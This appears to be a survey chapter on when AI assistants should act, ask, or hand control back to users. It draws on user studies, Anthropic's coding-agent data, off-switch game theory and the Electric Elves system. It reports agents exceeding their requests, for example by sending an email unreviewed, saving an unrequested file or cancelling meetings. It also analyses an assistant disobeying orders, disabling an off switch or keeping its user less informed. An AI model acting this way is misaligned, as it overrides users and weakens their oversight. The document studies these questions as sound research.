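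People can be reluctant to let an AI act for them even when it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and built three AI advisers for each person. One adviser matched the person's values in both its recommendations and its reasons, one only in its recommendations, and one only in its reasons. After seeing the advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas, participants considered whether to use any of them for new tasks. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when they would only be consulting an adviser, and in 38% when it would act for them.

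The fully matching adviser was available each time, so a clash of values cannot easily explain the increase. But the researchers used a questionnaire to infer what each person's values favoured, and some participants may have disagreed with the result. Caution was also reasonable, because Herrmann and colleagues' theorem implies that agreement on a handful of dilemmas falls far short of what a user would need before delegating every decision.

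### Actions that the user cannot take back

People's willingness to let an assistant act also depends on the action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The table gives the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
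|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without her authorization. This differs from disappointment with a bad result, and from confusion about what the agent did, because the students understood that it had sent the email.

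The agent may have had authorization, despite what the name suggests, because the task was to have it draft and send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. In the terms used here, that student had delegated the sending and then wished they had asked for a draft. The agent more clearly exceeded its request in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised to find that it had saved a file they hadn't asked for, even though the schedule was useful.

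A small calculation shows why people would want to approve an email but not a file search. Suppose that the travel assistant succeeds nine times in ten, that reviewing its choice before it pays takes 1 unit of the user's effort, and that she books the trip herself whenever she finds a mistake. On average she gets 7.6 with a review and 8 without one, so reviewing isn't worthwhile. But if each failure also does 20 units of damage that she can't undo, she gets only 6 without a review and still gets 7.6 with one. Damage that she can easily undo hardly affects the comparison, because she can wait until something goes wrong and then fix it.

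Other people's reactions are hard to undo. A student can send a professor a correction, but the professor has still read the first email. High stakes alone did not produce the same demand for approval. Finding the right version of an assignment had the lowest approval rating in the table, even though a student who submitted the wrong one could lose a grade. The agent only identified the file, so the student could check it before submitting it.

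The email was both irreversible and visible to others, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Students also rated it the least successful task, so doubts about quality may have added to their unease. A study that varied each of these three factors independently could separate their effects.

### What people want to keep for themselves

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of tasks. Its 289 respondents, all American adults who had used AI, each considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They answered "the entire amount" in 15.0% of cases, "none" in 16.0%, and something in between in the rest.

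Respondents were most willing to hand over communication and travel, where 25.3% and 21.1% of answers, respectively, were for full automation. They were least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% wanted no AI involvement. They were divided on personal finance, with 17.0% of answers for full automation and 18.7% for none.

People wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more, expected to save money, or had already used AI for the same task. Trust was a strong predictor even though the question was about an AI that could do the whole task, perhaps because respondents still doubted that it would do the task well or in their interest. Privacy concerns varied between areas of life, but they did not predict how much automation people wanted once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

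Respondents who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it. The one-task formula can represent this with a negative value for effort, e. If a user enjoys planning a trip and the activity is worth 1 to her, e is −1, and the success rate needed to justify delegating rises from 0.7 to 1.2. Because that is above 1, even an assistant that always succeeded would leave her worse off.

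Respondents also described in their own words how they would want the AI to do a task. In 48.0% of the answers that the researchers could classify, they asked it to do the task or produce the result itself, and in 66.2% they asked it to help or work alongside them. Many asked for both. One wanted an AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this wish to keep the final say, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or control. Others may have taken it for granted, and how many people seem to want a veto depends heavily on how researchers ask. When students who used OpenClaw were given a direct statement that they would prefer to approve important actions, their average agreement was 4.60 out of 5.

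### Changing who chooses during a task

People can also say they want one thing and do another a few minutes later. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a form of chess in which two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides how to move a piece of that type. On every turn, the human player chose one role and left the other to an AI, thereby delegating either the exact move or the broader choice of which type of piece to use.

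Before playing, seven of the eight participants said they would rather be the brain with a partner of similar strength. Across 381 turns, they chose to be the brain 189 times and the hand 192 times. Only three players did what they had said they would. But the researchers had not told them how strong the AI was, so some may have been following the preference they had stated for a weaker or stronger partner.

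Players changed roles on 133 turns. Before a change, their gaze wandered more over the board, and the position tended to be slightly more critical. In interviews, they said they let the AI name the piece when they had too many options or didn't know what to do. They preferred to name it themselves when they had to protect a valuable piece or feared a blunder. Similarly, a user planning a trip might let the assistant narrow down a long list of hotels but insist on choosing her flight to a wedding herself.

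Moves after a change of role were worse, losing an average of 0.43 pawns compared with 0.33 on other turns. Players changed roles more often in difficult positions, so the changes themselves may not have caused the mistakes. It is also unclear whether software could anticipate the changes. Nargund and colleagues trained a model to predict them from gaze, facial expression and the state of the game, and its best accuracy was 64.7%. Players kept the same role on about 65% of turns, so always predicting "no change" might have done as well. That comparison is rough because the researchers scored the model second by second rather than turn by turn. All of these results are tentative because the study had only eight players.

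### Approving and interrupting a deployed agent

Coding agents provide much more evidence about what people do when the work is their own. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action, though they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.

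As people gain experience with an agent, they give it more freedom and also interrupt it more. One possible reason is that users who have turned approvals off can't stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users are still watching. Another possible reason is that a turn without approvals can include more actions, which gives the user more to object to. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start, so experience may explain less of the difference.

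Users most commonly took control back to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), because they had received enough help to continue alone (7%), or because they wanted to do the next step, such as testing, themselves (7%). Since users often interrupted for reasons other than a mistake, interruptions are a poor measure of lost trust. Claude classified the reasons itself, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

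Most delegated work came in small pieces, with a median turn of about 45 seconds, although the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This split resembles Falcone and Castelfranchi's open delegation.

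People who knew most about a task handed over more of it at a time, so lack of skill was not the only reason people let the agent choose the method. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, and a novice's to about five. Experts can describe the task more precisely and spot errors sooner, which makes a long stretch of unsupervised work less risky.

Approvals show a similar division. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention.

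Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace approval requests with automated checks by default. Even so, the drop is hard to explain unless people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

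These records seem to conflict with the surveys, in which people ask to approve important actions. Much of the difference may come from the kind of work people delegate. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers are irreversible, so a programmer who turns off approvals may still want to see an email before it goes out. The effort of approving actions also matters. On that interface, there was some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where approving each step would take far longer. Survey respondents can ask for a veto without using it dozens of times a day. The testers had a veto over a dangerous command and used it about one time in seven, so a user who insists on approving everything may fail to stop the action she most wanted to control.

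## When should an assistant hand a decision to its user?

If people who have to approve every action stop paying attention, an assistant needs to choose which decisions to hand back. Suppose its only goal is to do what the user wants, but it is unsure what that is. It then has a reason to ask only if the user's answer might change what it does.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated asking the user as one more action with its own expected value. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment. Under Horvitz's rule, it should choose the option with the highest expected value.

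Suppose the travel assistant sees an email inviting the user to a conference in Lisbon, and let p be the probability that she wants to go. On a scale from 0 to 1, reserving a flight is worth 1 if she wants to go and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 1 if she doesn't want to go and 0.4 if she does, because she can still book the flight herself. Asking leads to the right result either way, but the interruption costs 0.1. The expected values are

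reserve: p
do nothing: 1 − 0.6p
ask: 0.9

The assistant should do nothing if p is below about 0.17, ask if p is between that and 0.9, and reserve the flight if p is above 0.9.

Interrupting the user lowers the value of asking, by an amount that depends on her situation, so the thresholds change too. If she is in a meeting and an interruption subtracts 0.3, the assistant should ask only when p is between 0.5 and 0.7. If an interruption subtracts more than 0.375, the assistant should never ask, and should reserve the flight whenever p is above 0.625. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or choose the two thresholds directly. It also waited longer to offer help with longer emails, because users wanted more time to read them first.

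### The off-switch game

LookOut asked because its designers had given it a rule for asking. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether an assistant that could avoid being stopped would have a reason of its own to let the user stop it. In their game, the assistant is considering one action. It can act at once, stop, or tell the user its plan and wait for her to allow or stop it. She knows what the action is worth to her, but the assistant doesn't.

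Suppose the assistant has found a cheap, non-refundable flight to Lisbon on Monday evening. The flight is worth 10 to the user if she is free that evening and −10 if she isn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she is free. Buying it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and not buying it is worth 0. If the assistant asks and the user never makes a mistake, she approves the flight only if she is free, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

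Asking is worth 4 more than buying at once, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10. It is worth 6 more than stopping, because it keeps the 60% chance of gaining 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistant's incentive to ask as its advantage over the better of the two alternatives, which is 4 here. They prove that if the user always chooses correctly, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. This is because a decision-maker can't expect to lose by getting free information before choosing.

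This argument holds only if the user's answer depends on what the flight is worth to her. If she approved or rejected it by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 1, and the assistant would do better to buy the flight without asking.

### Users who make mistakes

Real users fall somewhere between these two cases. Let ε be the probability that the user gives the wrong answer, whether or not the flight suits her. She then approves a good flight with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so asking is worth

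0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Asking is worth more than the 2 from buying at once if ε is below 0.4. If asking takes time she values at 1, it is worth 5 − 10ε, so ε must be below 0.3. If she values that time at 4 or more, asking is no better than buying at once, even if she never makes a mistake.

The assistant has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. If p is now the probability that the flight suits her, buying it is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10ε, ignoring the inconvenience of asking.

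| Probability that the flight suits her | Buy at once | Ask a user who never errs | Ask a user who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When p is above 0.5, asking beats buying only if the user's chance of making a mistake, ε, is less than the assistant's, 1 − p. This comparison works because the possible gain and loss are the same size. If the assistant is certain that buying is right, it gains nothing by asking a user who never errs and does worse by asking anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

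*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that a user makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of its model, the user would get a decision worth 10 wrong 12% of the time and a decision worth 1 wrong 45% of the time. It also assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the value of the action follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the best choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the user's error rate in each case.

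In the flight example, if the user rejects good flights at a rate x and approves bad ones at a rate y, asking is worth 6(1 − x) − 4y. If a nervous user rejects every bad flight and half the good ones, asking is still worth 3, compared with 2 for buying at once. If the user approves everything, asking is also worth 2. If a user approved every good flight but caught only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, asking would be worth about 2.5, and an interruption that lowered this value by 1 would make asking worse than buying at once.

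### Learning what the user wants

In these examples, the assistant starts with a probability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how it could arrive at one. The user sends the assistant a record of her choices, such as which of two flights she picked. She sometimes chooses the worse of two options, especially when they are close in value. The assistant estimates her preferences from the record, then acts, does nothing or asks her.

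Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty about its user's preferences should never ask a user who sometimes errs. If asking has any downside, it shouldn't ask even a user who never errs. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a user's preferences from 30 noisy choices, using four estimation methods. The assistant never asked when it kept only a single best estimate, but it sometimes asked with the other three methods, which also tracked how uncertain the estimate was.

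The paper concludes that designers should avoid models, such as standard neural networks, that give a best guess without a measure of uncertainty. The simulation adds little to the proof, because an assistant that treats its best guess as certain expects no benefit from asking someone who might be wrong. Designers could also address the problem by adding an uncertainty estimate to a neural network.

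Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for treating a user who errs as one who tries to minimise her own utility, which they consider unrealistic. The assumption does not affect the calculation for a single yes-or-no decision, because the only possible mistake is to choose the worse option, but it matters more when the assistant has to learn from her choices. If she mostly makes mistakes when two flights are almost equally good, those mistakes are a poor guide to how she would handle an important decision.

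She may also seem to have made a mistake when she hasn't. In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues show that people look irrational when forced to choose between options they can't compare. For example, a user might choose a scenic train journey one month and a quick flight the next, without thinking either is better. An assistant that took this for an error would raise its estimate of ε and ask her less often. It could avoid the problem by letting her say she can't choose.

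### What strict obedience costs and what it protects

An assistant that follows every order never has to decide whether to ask. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such an assistant with one that learns the user's preferences from her orders and then does what it thinks is best for her. If its model of her is correct, the second assistant does at least as well on average. It has to disobey some of her orders to do better than she would, so the best assistant of this kind is strictly obedient only if she always gives the best possible order.

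Suppose the user nearly always wants an aisle seat, so the assistant is 95% sure that she wants one on this trip. Suppose also that 10% of her orders are slips. If she orders a middle seat, Bayes' rule puts the probability that she really wants an aisle seat at 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. The assistant therefore buys an aisle seat against her order, which is the right choice about two times in three if its model is correct. An assistant like this can eventually gain more by disobeying a user who makes more mistakes, but the assistant also takes longer to learn what she wants.

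But the user may have ordered the middle seat to sit next to a colleague, while the assistant's model includes only price and type of seat. Milli and colleagues simulated assistants whose models left out things the user cared about, and found that they disobeyed too often and could do worse than strictly obedient ones. For example, an assistant whose model includes only price and travel time will never follow an order for a flight that is slower and more expensive than another, because no preference in its model could explain the order. Assistants whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than strictly obedient ones.

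Milli and colleagues suggest a way for an assistant to test whether its model leaves something out. The assistant obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model would have led it to follow each one if that order had come first. With their preferred method of estimation, a good model would nearly always have led it to obey. If the assistant finds that its model often wouldn't have, it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this approach improved results when the model was missing features and didn't make them worse when the model was complete.

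They conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their model leaves out the option of asking. The assistant could have asked whether the user really wanted the middle seat, which would have taken her a few seconds and probably avoided the mistake.

The flight example also shows why leaning towards asking can be sensible. Suppose the true chance that the user is free on Monday is 60%, but the assistant thinks it is 99%, and she answers wrongly 5% of the time. The assistant expects 9.8 from buying at once and 9.4 from asking, so it buys the flight. Buying is actually worth only 2 on average, and asking would have been worth 5.5. If the assistant instead thinks the chance is 60% when it is really 99%, it asks and gets 9.4 instead of 9.8. Overconfidence therefore loses 3.5, compared with 0.4 plus the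 inconvenience of asking for excessive caution. The losses from caution can still add up if the assistant has to make hundreds of decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence justified reduced its value to the user, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

An overconfident assistant can't be relied on to correct itself, because it uses the same faulty estimate to decide whether to ask. Carey raised this objection to the off-switch result in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, an assistant learns its user's goals by interacting with her. Carey argued that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that people should be able to redirect it anyway. According to *New paper*, an announcement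 of this work by the research institute MIRI, Carey wanted a guarantee that would depend on one small, verified part of the program instead of on all the assistant's beliefs about its user.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the user knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0. The assistant has obtained code for the job, and only it knows whether this is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

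| User's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and she approves it only on version 2.0. Legacy code averages 1 and modern code averages 2.5, counting refusals, so the overall average rises to 1.75.

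So even if the user never makes a mistake and the assistant wants only what she wants, the assistant can sometimes do best by acting without asking. But if it could tell her which code it had, she would make the right decision in all four cases, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is an optimal policy if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything it knows. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask.

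Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In another version of the example, she at first knows only whether her system is some kind of version 1 or some kind of version 2, and the best assistant always asks. When she learns the exact version, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking and asks only about the other, because she can now make better use of what she learns about the code from being asked. The average value rises from 1 to about 1.33.

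Garber and colleagues also consider a user who doesn't infer anything from being asked. More information can then lead to worse results, so the assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed, even though it shares her goals. They don't know how often these situations arise in practice. Asking less is good for the user in these examples as long as the numbers capture everything she cares about, but they leave out, for example, any value she places on being consulted.

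### Repeated questions

Most assistants make more than one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. When the assistant proposes the first action, the user tells it to shut down. The assistant correctly concludes that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the other. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the user reject an action without telling the assistant to shut down. If she chooses shutdown anyway, the assistant can infer that neither action is worthwhile.

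They also point out that people make more mistakes when they have to judge long plans. An assistant could ask about each small step, but the interruptions add up. Suppose the values are the same as in the flight example, and the user would misjudge a whole itinerary 30% of the time. Asking one question subtracts 1 and leaves 2, no better than acting at once. Asking six simpler questions might prevent every mistake, but it would subtract 6 and leave nothing. Freedman and Gleave think an assistant that asks only when it is unsure would be more useful than one that asks every time, as long as it judges its own uncertainty well. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies asking and overseeing across many steps without relying on uncertainty about preferences.

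### What each assumption contributes

The assistant's uncertainty gives it a reason to seek information, and the user's accuracy determines how useful her answer is. But the assistant has a reason to ask her in particular only if she is its best source. In the flight example, checking her calendar would be worth 5.5 if the assistant could do so without penalty and be right 95% of the time. Asking her would be worth only 4.5 if she were equally accurate, because asking carries a penalty of 1. Many users would be glad not to be interrupted, but an off switch is a more serious matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for the result, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational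 user.

Because the assistant shares the user's goal, a bad flight is a loss for both of them. If it cared only about a commission of 5, buying the flight at once would be worth 5 to it, while asking a user who never errs would be worth 3, because she would reject the flight 40% of the time. It would never ask, however uncertain it was about her plans. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the same point about the off-switch result, which applies only to an AI already trying to serve a human's interests. Getting an AI to do that is an unsolved problem.

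A designer can avoid relying on these assumptions by designing the assistant to stop when told. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues rank obeying a shutdown instruction strictly above any task, so no gain from the task could justify ignoring it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also makes deference a separate value, and proves that neither being open to correction nor being beneficial guarantees the other. An assistant with such a strict rule would stop even if it were wrongly certain that it should continue. It would also stop if the toddler in the car told it to, unless its designers specified whose instructions counted.

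## How can control pass back and forth as time runs out?

The calculations so far assume that the user answers as soon as the assistant asks. But she may be driving or in another meeting, and the decision may become less useful while the assistant waits. So the assistant has to decide how long to wait and whether to take the decision back if she doesn't answer. This is a central problem in adjustable autonomy, where an agent varies how much it decides for itself and passes control to people or other agents when they could do better.

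Much of the theory grew out of a system that at first handled transfers of control badly. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using the Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that helped run the researchers' working days. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, who all used the system, describe it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch and track its user's location. It asked questions through a dialog box on the user's workstation or through a handheld device.

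The assistant Friday most often had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time, and this was also its hardest decision. The user could usually judge this better than Friday could, but her colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for her answer. The assistants had no interests of their own and aimed to do what was best for the whole group.

### Four failures

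The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday should act or ask.

Early tests went well, but when the second tree called for asking the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time because a user hadn't replied. The developers then added a time-out, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This helped, but the system failed in four ways when the group ran it around the clock.

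Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too broadly from its examples. Its decision trees did not take into account that a mistake would do more harm here than in an ordinary meeting. Pynadath's Friday asked him what to do about the group's weekly research meeting, then cancelled it when he did not reply within five minutes. Friday was right to ask, but the time-out forced it to make a decision that it was bad at making. It could have postponed the meeting instead to give him longer to reply.

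Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each delay followed a rule it had learned, but it didn't account for how annoying the whole series would be or check whether one long delay would be better. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after another time-out. Users took about two days on average to decide whether to present, so five minutes without a reply was almost no evidence of what he wanted.

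Scerri and colleagues accepted that the decision trees might have learned to avoid these mistakes, but only with a very large amount of training data. They concluded that Friday needed to be able to pass control back and forth, and to plan those transfers in advance.

### Planning a series of transfers

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. Some steps give control to a person or an agent, sometimes with a time limit. Others change the plan to allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing a meeting. In the notation, H stands for the human, A for the assistant and D for a change of plan.

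| Strategy | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the user and waits for as long as she takes |
| H(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| H(5)DH(10)A | Asks, waits five minutes, postpones the meeting, waits up to ten more minutes, then decides |

When the original Friday asked a question, it followed H. With the time-out, it followed H(5)A for every decision, whatever was at stake.

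The value of a strategy depends on the expected quality of each party's decision (including the harm a mistake would do), the chance of a reply at each moment, the harm done by leaving the decision unmade, and what is lost by gaining more time. Horvitz's LookOut compared the values of acting and asking, and it could leave out the last three quantities because Horvitz assumed that the user would answer promptly.

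### How long to wait

Suppose a meeting is due to start and Friday asks its user whether her colleagues should begin without her. Her decision would be worth 10 and Friday's 6. Replies arrive at a constant rate of 0.2 per minute, so a reply takes five minutes on average, which is what Scerri and colleagues estimated for a user in her office. Her colleagues grow more impatient as time passes, so waiting t minutes subtracts t²/10 from the value of the decision.

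At any moment, waiting slightly longer brings a small chance of getting her decision, which is worth 4 more than Friday's. With a reply rate of 0.2, this chance is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per minute. The cost of waiting goes up by t/5 per minute. Friday should therefore take control back when t/5 = 0.8, which is after 4 minutes. In general, if W(t) is the cost of waiting, λ is the reply rate, and Q_H and Q_A are the values of the two decisions, the best time to take control back satisfies

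W′(t) = λ(Q_H − Q_A)

as long as waiting becomes more expensive with every minute. To find the value of a whole strategy, H(T)A, we add up the value of a reply at each moment before T and the value of Friday's own decision if no reply has come by then:

∫₀ᵀ 0.2e^(−0.2t)(10 − t²/10) dt + e^(−0.2T)(6 − T²/10)

| Longest wait (minutes) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 7.01 |
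| 4 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 7.21 |
| 10 | 6.49 |
| No limit | 5.00 |

Asking the user with no time limit is worse here than never asking, even though the user makes better decisions than Friday. A five-minute limit is almost as good as the best one. But if Friday's decision were worth −20, because it might cancel a meeting with the director, the best limit would be 30 minutes, with an expected value of 5.0, while a five-minute limit would give −2.4. This is how the time-out could improve Friday's performance on most days and still cause disasters.

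Slow replies have the opposite effect. Users took about an hour to reply when Friday contacted them on a handheld device. With the original values of 10 and 6, Friday should then wait only 20 seconds for a reply, because the chance of getting one in any given minute is too small to justify keeping people in the room.

How the penalty for waiting grows also matters. If it rises by the same amount each minute and the reply rate stays constant, Friday has no reason to change course partway through. At a penalty of 0.5 per minute, the 0.8 it expects to gain is always larger, so it should ask and wait as long as necessary. At a penalty of 1 per minute, it shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general result about when taking control back is worthwhile, and found that it nearly always was in the Electric Elves.

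### Buying time

Now suppose that Friday can also postpone the meeting. This carries a penalty of 0.5, but everyone goes back to their desks, so the penalty for waiting starts again from zero. If 4 minutes have passed without a reply, Friday can make a decision worth 6, or it can postpone and give the user another 4 minutes, which is worth 7.25 − 0.5 = 6.75. Friday should postpone in this situation as long as the penalty for doing so is less than 1.25.

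Because postponing is a better fallback than deciding, Friday should postpone sooner, after about 3.25 minutes. It should then wait up to 4 more minutes before making the decision itself. This gives the user a little over 7 minutes in total to answer, and the expected value rises from 7.25 to 7.61.

If a second postponement also carries a penalty of 0.5, the same comparison applies, and Friday should keep postponing until the user replies. The assistant that delayed a meeting almost 50 times behaved much like this. In reality, each delay annoys people more than the last, and this rising penalty gives Friday a reason to stop. Scerri and colleagues prove that any number of changes can be the best one, depending on the penalties and reply rates.

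In their model, buying time is most useful when the reply rate is neither very high nor very low. A user who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time, and one who hardly ever answers is unlikely to reply even with it.

### From strategies to a policy

Users moved around during the day, so their reply rates kept changing. The developers therefore replaced Friday's decision trees with a Markov decision process. Its state included who had control, whether the user had replied, where she was, how close the meeting was and whether Friday had already postponed it. Friday could ask the user, wait, announce that she would or wouldn't attend, postpone the meeting by various lengths of time, or cancel it.

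The rewards combined the four quantities above. Friday gained reward when a meeting went ahead, and more if its user attended. It lost reward for making her colleagues wait, changing their plans or interrupting her, and contacting her by phone counted as a bigger interruption than a dialog box. A fourth postponement of the same meeting carried an infinite penalty, so Friday could postpone a meeting at most three times.

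Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, and a standard algorithm found the best action for each state. The resulting policy contained many strategies, and the user's movements and replies determined which one Friday followed. Under one policy, for example, Friday would ask the user, wait, and in some situations then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval. The developers supplied the probabilities and penalties, whereas some later systems learn from experience when to switch control.

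Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes itself. None of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early.

These results come from a single research group testing its own software without a comparison group. Some members started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. This adaptation may have made Friday's job easier. Users also felt they had less privacy because the system posted their locations on a web page. *Electric Elves*, a later retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), includes privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons.

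A full MDP was sometimes unnecessary. The group also used the assistants to run auctions that decided who would give the next research talk. Conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the developers could replace the MDP with three lines of code that followed a single HA strategy. In three past auctions, the MDP closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left. The three-line version would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

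Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to see whether longer strategies were useful elsewhere. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, the assistant usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When the harm from waiting rose quickly, it gave that member a brief chance to answer and then decided for itself. The longest strategies were best between these extremes.

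### Why Friday asked most at middling costs

When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for changing a plan in Friday's MDP, the number of states in which the assistant asked the user rose and then fell, though one might expect it to keep rising. Friday had the least autonomy when the penalty was moderate.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that the user will be late. Postponing the meeting costs k, and starting on time costs 10 if she is late. Asking her costs 1, and she always answers promptly and correctly. The expected costs are

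postpone: k
start on time: 5
ask, then follow her answer: 1 + k/2

If k is below 2, Friday should postpone the meeting without asking, because an unnecessary delay does little harm. If k is above 8, it should start the meeting on time without asking, because even a useful delay is barely worth it. Friday needs her answer only when k is between 2 and 8.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a different reason. When the penalty was low, Friday could decide well enough by itself. When it was high, waiting for a user who might not reply was too risky, even though Friday was likely to make a worse decision than she would.

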